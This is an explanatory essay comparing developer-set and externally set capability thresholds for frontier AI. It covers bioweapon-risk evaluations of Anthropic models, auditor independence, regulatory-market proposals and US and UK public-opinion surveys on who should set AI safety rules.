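# Self-designed versus externally set thresholds for frontier AI safety

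## What a safety threshold is and who can set it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Several of the companies that build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer lists the severe dangers it tests its models for, such as help with making a biological weapon, and describes how capable a model must be before the company acts. That level of capability is called a threshold. The developer also commits to a response, which may be stronger safeguards, restricted access or a halt. Most developers choose their own thresholds, run most of the tests themselves and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

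Developers also have a financial stake in whether their models cross a threshold, since crossing one can delay a release or shrink the market for a model. This is partly why people disagree about whether self-designed thresholds deserve as much trust as standards from an outside body, and about what auditors and outside testers could add. The answer depends a good deal on which part of setting and checking thresholds outsiders take over.

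### From the first frameworks to the Seoul commitments

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, put the idea forward in 2023. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework on 19 September that year, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of 2023. Publishing a framework was voluntary at that stage.

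In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to hold back development or release if they could not reduce the risks. The commitments leave the choice of thresholds to the companies, which should define them "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The companies must also explain how outsiders take part, if they do, in assessing the models' risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* reproduces both provisions. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

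Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. California law and the European Union's code of practice now also call for thresholds, but largely let the developer decide their level.

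### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) sorts thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training computation is easy to measure, and until now models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But better algorithms can give a small model dangerous abilities, and a very large model may have only harmless ones. The Forum therefore recommends compute only as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look, which is roughly how laws use it.

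A risk threshold is a limit on the expected harm itself, usually stated as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths. Aviation regulators set one when they cap the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they understand how aircraft fail and have long records of failures, but nobody has comparable records for frontier AI.

A capability threshold is a specified ability that would make a model unacceptably risky if the developer added no safeguards. One of the Forum's examples is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

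An outcome-based threshold starts with a catastrophe to avoid. The developer writes out scenarios that could lead to it and asks whether the model would uniquely enable one of them. Meta's framework takes this form. One of its outcomes is the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario for that outcome, small groups of such people reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures.

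Capability thresholds are the most common of the four because they rely on what a developer can examine before release. To estimate the risk of a biological attack, an analyst would have to know roughly how many people would attempt one, how much the model raises their chance of success, how often safeguards would stop them, and how much harm would follow. Testers can measure something close to the second quantity, but the others depend on criminals, defences and luck. A capability threshold uses the part that can be tested as a proxy for the whole risk. However, the same ability may be far more dangerous in one setting than in another, and a capability threshold alone does not account for this.

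Most frameworks address part of this problem in two steps, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains. First the developer asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer asks whether the model is acceptable to release or train further with the planned safeguards. A model that crosses a capability threshold can therefore still be released, but the developer must answer the second question first.

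How much a model helps an attacker depends on the baseline, meaning the help that was already available. OpenAI measures assistance to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's framework, as the Forum described it in mid-2025, used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with existing tools. A fixed baseline keeps the standard steady, but it puts a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals ignore the standard. A baseline that moves with existing tools can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little to what is already available, so the total danger grows without any model crossing a threshold.

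Companies also set different thresholds for the same danger. In the excerpts that METR collected, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it can meaningfully help anyone with a basic relevant technical background create a known threat. A model reaches Microsoft's "High" level when it gives meaningful help with a known threat to someone of medium skill, such as a person with a science education, and "Critical" when it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. Magic, a smaller developer, asks whether a non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent. A model could plausibly reach one of these thresholds but not another, so readers learn little from the statement that a model "did not reach the threshold" unless they also know the threshold's wording.

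### Five tasks

Risk managers in older fields separate deciding what risk is acceptable from measuring the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. Under this standard, an organisation first decides how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. It then identifies possible harms, analyses their likelihood and consequences, compares the results with its criteria, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable. For AI thresholds, it helps to divide the analysis further, because one organisation often writes a test that another runs. The five tasks are then setting the threshold, designing the test, running it, judging whether the model has crossed the threshold, and enforcing the consequence.

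Different parties can take on each task. Designing a good biology test takes expertise, and running it takes access to the model, often to a version without safeguards. Enforcement takes power over the company. Setting the threshold is the least technical of the five tasks because it means deciding how much danger other people should bear for the sake of the benefits. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, accepts that this decision ultimately requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures".

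Proposals for outside checks differ mainly in which of these tasks they assign to someone other than the developer. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether a developer followed its own framework. In an adequacy assessment, an outsider judges whether the framework, if followed, would keep the risk acceptably low. Under a government licence, a developer may not release a model until a public authority approves it. The table shows each arrangement in its pure form.

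| Task | Purely self-set scheme | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment | Government licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Developer | Developer | Developer proposes; assessor judges whether it is strict enough | Government, or a standards body it names |
| Designing the test | Developer, sometimes with contractors | Developer | Developer; assessor may find the test too weak | Government or an approved laboratory |
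| Running the test | Developer | Developer; auditor checks the records | Developer; assessor may repeat it | Approved laboratory, or developer under official rules |
| Judging whether the model crossed | Developer | Developer; auditor checks that it followed its procedure | Assessor reaches its own view | Government |
| Enforcing the consequence | Developer | Developer; auditor reports breaches | Developer, unless a law gives the assessor's finding force | Government, by refusing or withdrawing the licence |

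A company with lax thresholds could pass every compliance audit, because the auditor takes the thresholds as given. The Seoul text already separates a framework's adequacy from a company's adherence to it. Real arrangements are often mixed. For instance, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, giving an outside opinion on a judgment Anthropic had already made. METR published its review of the version it first received, along with an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. Anthropic kept responsibility for the other tasks and for the decision.

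### One threshold from wording to decision

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, show how the tasks fit together in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains the current wording. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, published with the model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic describes this as a well-resourced team using the model for the whole job, from design to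 dissemination, instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

Anthropic set both thresholds and can rewrite them. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated novel-weapons threshold among recent policy changes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the new version is based only on whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a novel weapon.

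Neither definition contains a number, so applying them depends heavily on the tests. Outside organizations helped design several of these. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote a virology test that includes images, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics worked with Anthropic on two tests of biological sequence design and prediction. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of the model in-house.

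For CB-1, Anthropic sets a score on each automated test that it would consider notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the notable score of 0.80. On the virology examination it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past screening at gene-synthesis companies, meeting all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1, said that full confidence was hard to reach, and treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

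The evidence on CB-2 relies more on human opinion. Experts worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

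A second exercise pointed somewhat the other way. Five teams, each pairing biologists with people skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. The teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, agreed that generalists with the model largely overcame the gap in expertise. That sounds close to what CB-2 describes, but the task was defensive, and the specialists were plant pathologists, not world-leading weapons specialists. The definition of CB-2 gives no rule for weighing one result against the other.

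Anthropic itself weighed the evidence and determined that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It had reached the same conclusion about the earlier Mythos 5, but called that "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

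Anthropic reached the same pair of verdicts again in the autumn. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as reaching CB-1, as Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 5 in July. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, had still not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the Mythos 5.2 system card that give some idea of the margin. Graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model; the equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, as did 14 of 16 in the other. But no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work.

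Mowshowitz agreed with the decision because he thought it unlikely that a modest improvement had carried the model over the threshold. His agreement carries some weight, since in the same review he rejected Anthropic's parallel decision on automated AI research. But he also asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and described such marginal assessments as "a function of vibes" that mostly lead to good decisions. His larger worry is a sudden jump. Each model does a little better than the last, and each time the remaining weaknesses justify the verdict that it falls below the threshold. At some point somebody will find a way around those weaknesses, and Mowshowitz is not convinced that the method would catch the change in advance. This seems a strong objection to tests of this kind, whoever runs them, because an outside laboratory using the same exercises would be just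 as likely to miss the jump.

The last step is to apply safeguards. For models it treats as CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers that screen conversations in real time, limits who can get exemptions, and protects the model against theft. The verdict does not determine the safeguards by itself. Anthropic judged both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, but still chose wider restrictions on dual-use biology research for Mythos 5 and kept them for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable is available to all users with strong biology safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos.

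Enforcement can fail even when the judgment is sound. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when it first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. More careful wording of CB-1 would not have prevented this lapse, which Anthropic itself disclosed in its August Risk Report.

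### Being trusted and deserving trust

Mowshowitz accepted a verdict while doubting the method behind it, and the word "trust" is too imprecise to describe that position. Trust is a person's willingness to take a company's or an agency's word for something. Trustworthiness is a quality of the company or agency, and depends on whether its judgments are honest and usually right, including when acting on the right answer is expensive. People may trust a company with weak thresholds and disbelieve a careful one.

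They also need different evidence. Surveys can show whom people say they trust. Evidence of who deserves trust would include whether outsiders who repeat a developer's tests get the same results, whether the developer kept to its threshold when that meant losing a launch, and whether it missed dangers that later came to light. Outside agreement with the Mythos 5.2 decision is weak evidence that the developer deserves trust. It would be stronger if the case had been close or if the answer had gone against the company's commercial interest.

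Official reliance is what laws and official decisions accept as sufficient, whatever officials privately think. A legislature may let developers set their own thresholds without believing that they are especially honest, because the state has too few people able to test a frontier model or because legislators cannot agree on a level. Official reliance also doesn't measure public confidence, since voters may want a government regulator even where the law lets companies set the thresholds. And a large majority in favor of such a regulator would not show that its staff could tell a CB-1 model from a CB-2 model any better than Anthropic can.

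## Theory: when a developer's own threshold should be believed

A developer's statement that its model is below a threshold deserves belief if the developer is in a position to know and would lose something by being wrong. Most of the case for self-set thresholds concerns what developers are in a position to know, while most of the case against them concerns whether developers would lose anything by being wrong.

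### The developer's case

A developer has more access to its model than anyone outside the company. It holds the model itself, can test versions without safeguards, and employs the people who watched the model's abilities grow during training. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the US government is trying to catch up. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) argues for binding thresholds set by regulators, but concedes that developers are currently better placed to evaluate their own models and safeguards.

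However, the think tank CNAS (2025) also says that the companies lack the national-security expertise needed to judge how likely an attack is. So a developer's knowledge is most useful for running a test, and less useful for deciding which result should cause alarm.

A company can also correct a badly drawn threshold quickly. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. Governments rarely move at that speed. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, cite an international effort to harmonise medical-device rules that began in 1992 and had failed after twenty years, largely because countries could not coordinate the necessary changes to their laws. (Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar; Jack Clark works at Anthropic.)

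Finally, a company can use a published threshold to bind itself. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped its original policy would make staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. It also hoped that rivals would feel pressure to publish similar policies, which might grow into industry standards or laws, and that once a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act too.

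### What a promise has to cost

Political scientists call this kind of commitment a costly signal, meaning a statement or action whose sender suffers a penalty for backing down. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in 2023. It classes a public commitment to test models as "tying hands", because the company suffers a penalty only if it breaks the promise. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, compared this mechanism with three others in experiments and found that tying hands could make a sender more credible when the penalty for backing down was high, but not when it was low. The credibility of a published threshold therefore depends on how large the penalty is for ignoring it.

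A simple inequality shows what the penalty has to outweigh. Suppose a developer would gain G by releasing a model that has crossed its threshold, and would lose R in reputation if outsiders noticed. If they notice with probability d, self-interest keeps the developer to its promise only while

d × R > G

G grows as models become more valuable. Vague wording lowers d, because outsiders cannot easily show that a breach occurred. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, notes that reasonable observers could disagree about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework. He cites British government guidance that thresholds should be ones on which several observers with the same information would agree. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons does not meet that standard.

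The right to rewrite the policy reduces R. A company that relaxes its threshold in January and releases the model in February has broken no promise. The revision may still reduce trust in the company. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, some people lost trust in its other commitments, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. But losing the trust of people who read safety policies closely may matter little to a company compared with the revenue from a frontier model.

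Making the promise stricter does not necessarily help, because the developer also runs the test. According to Williams and Freund, one reason Anthropic gave for its revision was that the company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The heavier the consequence, the less an outsider should trust a finding that the model stayed below the threshold. Anthropic responded by lightening the consequence, but one could equally keep it and have someone else decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

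By the same reasoning, a developer's statements are highly believable when they go against its commercial interest, as when a company declares its own model dangerous and accepts a delay because of it. Williams and Freund similarly think that pausing would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously.

### When rivals do not wait

The analysis so far has assumed a single developer. When there are competitors, caution puts a company at a disadvantage even if everyone believes its threshold. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, describe this as a collective action problem: each company gains by building faster than the others, safety work is slow and expensive, and no single company can change the pace of the rest.

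*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) roughly quantifies the problem with a model in which two companies race for a large prize. A company that skips precautions works s times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If the prize is much larger than the cost of precautions and nobody checks, the companies are jointly better off taking precautions whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, but they settle into doing so only when it is above 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, then at any risk of disaster between 33% and 78% both companies skip them, although they would do better if neither did. This counts only the companies' own payoffs. Including harm to everyone else would widen the range in which precautions are worthwhile.

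Real developers are not so symmetrical, and the numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates. The logic still explains why a sincere developer might write an exit clause into its threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Ayobami objects that competing companies should not decide when to abandon safeguards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further, arguing that a company cannot credibly promise to maintain its safety standards without outside enforcement, however good its intentions.

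If that is right, outside rules could benefit the companies they bind. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find such a case in a formal model. A regulator sets minimum safety levels, a general-purpose developer invests in safety and performance, and specialist firms then adapt the product and share the revenue. Suitable minimums for both the developer and the specialists act as a commitment device and can leave all of these companies better off. But a weak minimum for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe than no rule at all, because the developer can cut its own safety spending and rely on the specialists to make up for it. The model has only one general-purpose developer, so it does not show that common rules would end a race between several.

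### The same scrutiny for outside setters

An outside regulator has no launch to protect, but much of what it knows about a model comes from the company that built it. Hadfield and Clark list this dependence among the subtler routes to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the body that oversees it. Others are lobbying, campaign finance and professional networks that regulators and companies share.

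Standards bodies are not obviously safer. The technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) consist of industry experts, most of whom work for companies that will adopt the standards. ISO's AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a business to adopt a responsible-AI policy, set objectives and assess impacts against them, but the business chooses the objectives and works out the technical detail. A developer could therefore meet an external standard while setting every threshold itself.

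Hadfield and Clark's deeper complaint is that private engineers should not settle contested trade-offs for the public. They contrast AI with steam boilers, for which a private institute could write safety standards in 1836 because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. Catastrophic AI risk falls somewhere in between, because nearly everyone agrees that a model should not help start a pandemic, but people disagree about how much legitimate biology research to restrict to reduce that risk.

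Elected governments have a better claim to make that choice, though their decisions may not last. A 2023 US executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety information with the government, and a new administration rescinded it in January 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the episode to show that AI safety needs commitments that last much longer than political timescales. After a well-publicised accident, pressure may instead lead legislators to dictate technical details they do not understand.

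But outside standards can be quick and precise. China turned its 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical tests fairly quickly. Under the resulting standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. These tests concern the content of answers, which is much easier to check than whether a model could replace a weapons expert. Hadfield and Clark add that nobody yet knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of the systems.

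### A worked example

How much the choice of setter matters depends on the errors that each arrangement makes. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 80% of all models are acceptably safe and 20% are dangerous. A developer's own test clears 99% of the safe models and, because the threshold is lenient and the company sometimes applies it carelessly, 60% of the dangerous ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a cleared model is safe:

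P(safe | cleared) = (0.99 × 0.80) / (0.99 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.792 / 0.912 = 86.8%

Before the test, an outsider would have given the model an 80% chance of being safe, and the developer's clearance has raised that by less than seven percentage points.

A compliance auditor would stop the careless application but leave the lenient threshold in place, so 50% of dangerous models would still pass. The probability that a model that passes is safe rises only to 0.792 / 0.892, or 88.8%. With a strict external standard that passes 20% of dangerous models, it is 0.792 / 0.832, or 95.2%. The table shows the same results for 1,000 models and adds a version of the strict standard that also blocks a fifth of the safe models.

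| Arrangement | Safe models cleared | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models blocked | Chance that a cleared model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | 792 | 120 | 8 | 86.8% |
| Compliance audit added | 792 | 100 | 8 | 88.8% |
| Strict external standard | 792 | 40 | 8 | 95.2% |
| Strict standard that blocks a fifth of safe models | 640 | 40 | 160 | 94.1% |

Blocking 152 more safe models, as in the last row, hardly changes how far one can trust a pass, so the final column leaves out most of the loss. Those models might have been useful for medicine or for defending computer networks. Whether the strict standard is worth it depends on how bad a dangerous release would be, and the example gives no figure for that.

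The example also assumes that the external standard is better. The improvement comes entirely from passing 20% of dangerous models instead of 60%, not from who set the standard. A regulator that knew too little to design a better test might also pass 60%, and its approval would then be exactly as informative as the developer's.

The share of safe models is an assumption too. If only half of new models were safe, a model cleared by the developer would have a 62% chance of being safe, and one cleared under the strict standard would have an 83% chance. The rules could also change that share, since a company that expects a strict test may work harder to make its model pass honestly, or to learn how to beat the test.

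The developer's test looks far more reliable when the result goes against the developer. It fails 8 safe models and 80 dangerous ones, so a model that fails is dangerous with probability 80/88, or 91%. An outsider can therefore doubt most passing results and still believe nearly every failing one without contradiction.

A second tester would help only if it made different mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a formula for this, written for AI systems that audit other AI systems. If two testers each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). In the example, p is 0.6 for dangerous models. Two independent testers would both pass 36% of them. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 48%, and with perfect correlation it is 60%, the same as with one tester. At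 a correlation of 0.5, any number of testers amounts to at most two independent opinions. This limits what an outside laboratory can add by reusing the developer's exercises, even if it has no financial tie to the company.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

The compliance auditor in the example did the job honestly. In practice, an auditor that hopes to keep its client has a reason to find the developer's model acceptable. It can do so without lying, by accepting a doubtful explanation, agreeing to a narrow scope, or describing a serious weakness in mild language.

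Letting a developer choose its auditor can do damage even without such pressure. Suppose five honest auditors would each independently pass a borderline dangerous model with a probability of 30% (also an invented figure). If the developer can consult them quietly and hire whichever one is satisfied, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Nobody has behaved corruptly, but the public sees a clean report and never learns that the developer consulted other auditors.

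Ghanem and Al-Bander grade this kind of independence from 0 to 3. A company reviewing itself scores 0, another team in the same reporting line scores 1, and a separate organisation paid by the company scores 2. A score of 3 requires that someone other than the company appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access. Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the auditor's technical independence and the integrity of the evidence in the same way, and the audit as a whole receives the lowest of the three grades. An audit by a government-paid auditor would therefore score poorly if it relied on records that the developer could alter.

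*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets stricter rules on auditors' financial ties when an audit claims a stronger conclusion. At the lowest of its four levels of assurance, auditors disclose conflicts of interest. The second level adds cooling-off periods and limits an auditor's dependence on any one source of revenue, and at the third, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. This order seems sensible, since a conflict of interest matters more when people will rely on the verdict for a larger decision. The best evidence on how much payment changes auditors' findings would come from industries with longer records.

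A developer could pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. If it paid a fee into a common fund and a public authority assigned the auditor, the developer could not shop around for a favorable one, and taxpayers would not bear the cost.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark have proposed a system that leaves both powers with the developer but requires the auditor to hold a government licence. They first described these "regulatory markets" in a 2019 preprint, when Clark worked at OpenAI. The government decides what outcome regulation must achieve. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, develop ways of achieving it and apply for a licence. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one and can switch. The government audits the private regulators and may suspend or revoke their licences.

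The proposal addresses both sides of the argument about thresholds by having an accountable government decide how much risk is acceptable and leaving the technical work to specialists with commercial reasons to improve their tests. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest that an expert group license firms that do red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The group would assess whether a firm's methods warrant high confidence that a model does not increase the ability of non-state actors to produce certain biological agents. It would start with that general principle and add more specific requirements or metrics as it learned.

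One objection is that developers will prefer lenient regulators, and that regulators will be lenient to win their business. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger of collusion. In their design, private regulators compete on price and efficiency but not on quality, because any that miss the government's required outcome lose their licence. They also expect rivals to report one another for cheating. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar case for the licensed verifiers in the proposed FRONTIER Act. He argues that no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and that the threat of losing the licence deters shoddy or biased work.

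The point about reputation is only partly reassuring, because developers want a fast and competent verifier but not necessarily a strict one. A reputation for strictness would attract clients only if customers, insurers or courts gave more weight to a strict verifier's approval.

That leaves the licence, which the government can revoke only if it discovers that a verifier has been lenient. For self-driving cars, another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, the government could compare accident rates among the companies that each verifier oversees. But AI catastrophes are never supposed to happen, so a lax verifier and a rigorous one may have identical records until the first disaster. The government would have to repeat some of the tests or judge the verifiers' methods itself, and either would take some of the scarce expertise that the market was meant to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that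 governments would still have to hire technical experts and fund oversight properly, and that their model cannot fix a lack of political will.

How the government pays private regulators also matters. In Bova and colleagues' model, these regulators choose between paying for good detection and doing a poor job cheaply. A flat payment does not affect this choice, because poor regulators collect it too. A bounty for each unsafe company caught undermines itself, because companies that face a good regulator behave safely, and the regulator then catches nobody and cannot recover the cost of good detection. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators routinely and withholding the money when they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found. When the risks were uncertain, their simulated markets balanced safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation did. But this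 payment scheme, like the threat to revoke a licence, works only if the government can find out what the regulators missed.

The size of the industry is a further difficulty. Hadfield and Clark say that a competitive market for verifiers is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given type of AI. Losing one of so few clients could ruin a verifier, which gives each developer considerable power over it. And if only two verifiers exist, the government may hesitate to close one. Having a public authority assign verifiers to developers would reduce the developers' power, but it would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark are counting on to produce better tests.

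## Opinion surveys and choice experiments: whom the public trusts to set the standard

Outsiders have good theoretical reasons to doubt a developer that declares its own model safe, and the public seems to share that doubt. Across many surveys, few people want each AI company to write its own safety rules, but it is less clear who they think should write them instead. Large majorities of Americans want the government to have power over AI companies, but well under half say they trust it to regulate AI. People often trust independent experts more than either the government or the companies.

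The pollsters asked respondents about "rules", "standards" or "decisions". None described a capability threshold and asked who should set it, so readers have to infer which part of setting or checking a threshold each answer relates to.

### Writing the rules and running the tests

The polling firm Gallup came closest to separating these tasks. In 2025 it surveyed a nationally representative sample of US adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. 54% said the US government should write them, 53% wanted companies to write a shared set together, and 16% would let each company write its own.

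Those shares add up to 123%, so people could evidently give more than one answer. At least 7% must have chosen both government rules and rules set jointly by companies, and as many as 53% could have. The figures therefore don't show whether Americans are divided between the two or mostly want both.

Gallup's 53% figure suggests that about half of Americans would accept thresholds that all the developers agreed on among themselves, which would still be self-regulation. They may object mainly to a company acting alone. But Gallup did not say who would enforce the shared rules, so respondents may have imagined something stricter than a voluntary code.

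Gallup also asked who should test AI systems for safety before release. Independent experts were chosen by 72%, the government by 48% and each company by 37%, again with several answers allowed. People were more than twice as willing to let a company test its own model as to let it write its own rules. That fits the view that setting thresholds is the task developers have the weakest claim to. However, people who chose all three testers may have meant only that company tests are fine as long as others test too.

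In the same survey, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. The rules had the support of 79% of Republicans, 79% of independents and 88% of Democrats. Gallup did not ask respondents which rules they had in mind.

A year later the polling company Verasight found even larger majorities for outside checks. It surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 and published the wording of every question in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). 89% supported making companies submit their most powerful systems to independent, third-party evaluators before deployment. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 81% would let the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk". Support differed little by party: Verasight's *What do Americans from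 both parties agree on?* (2026) puts it at 91% among Democrats and 87% among Republicans for independent review, and at 83% and 80% for the blocking power.

These majorities are probably somewhat inflated. Respondents could support or oppose each measure, strongly or not, but could not say they had no view. Verasight also mentioned no drawbacks to the measures, such as a delayed release or a higher price. People tend to agree with sensible-sounding safety measures, and "found to pose a risk" does not specify who found the risk or how large it was. Answers to a question like this are good evidence that hardly anybody objects to outside review in principle, but little evidence of how much anyone would give up for it.

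British surveys show similar views, but the results depend on the wording. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, surveyed more than 3,500 UK residents with the Alan Turing Institute in 2024/25. According to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*, nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators could halt the use of AI products that posed a risk of serious harm. More than 75% said that government or independent regulators, "rather than private companies alone", should oversee AI safety. Because of the word "alone", people who want companies and regulators to share the work would also agree with that statement. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence* reports that on another question in the same survey, 58% thought the job should go to an independent regulator.

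In December 2025 the Institute published a poll in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, as CIR Magazine reported in *Public support independent AI regulation*. The rise from 58% to 89% in about a year is probably due more to differences in the question than to a change in public opinion.

### Trust in companies, governments and experts

People can want an institution to have power over AI without trusting it to use that power well. The largest survey to ask about trust was run by YouGov for an AI developer, Anthropic (2026), which released the findings as the first Anthropic Public Record. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for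 the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

Companies came last, but only five points behind the federal government. With a sample of this size, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Only 20% of respondents trusted the federal government to make the decisions, though 71% said that the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. At least 51% therefore wanted the government involved without expressing that trust.

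Low trust in government to regulate AI is partly specific to the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% in Singapore, 39% in Great Britain and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. Most of the detailed polling on AI safety comes from the United States and Britain, so its findings about public trust in government may not apply to other countries.

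The American figure also depends on the question. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively. Stanford HAI reports that 44% trusted it and 47% distrusted it. Trust in the European Union was almost as high, at 43%. Anthropic, Ipsos and Pew thus put Americans' trust in their government on AI at 20%, 31% and 44% respectively, all within one year. None of these is the true level, but all three are below half.

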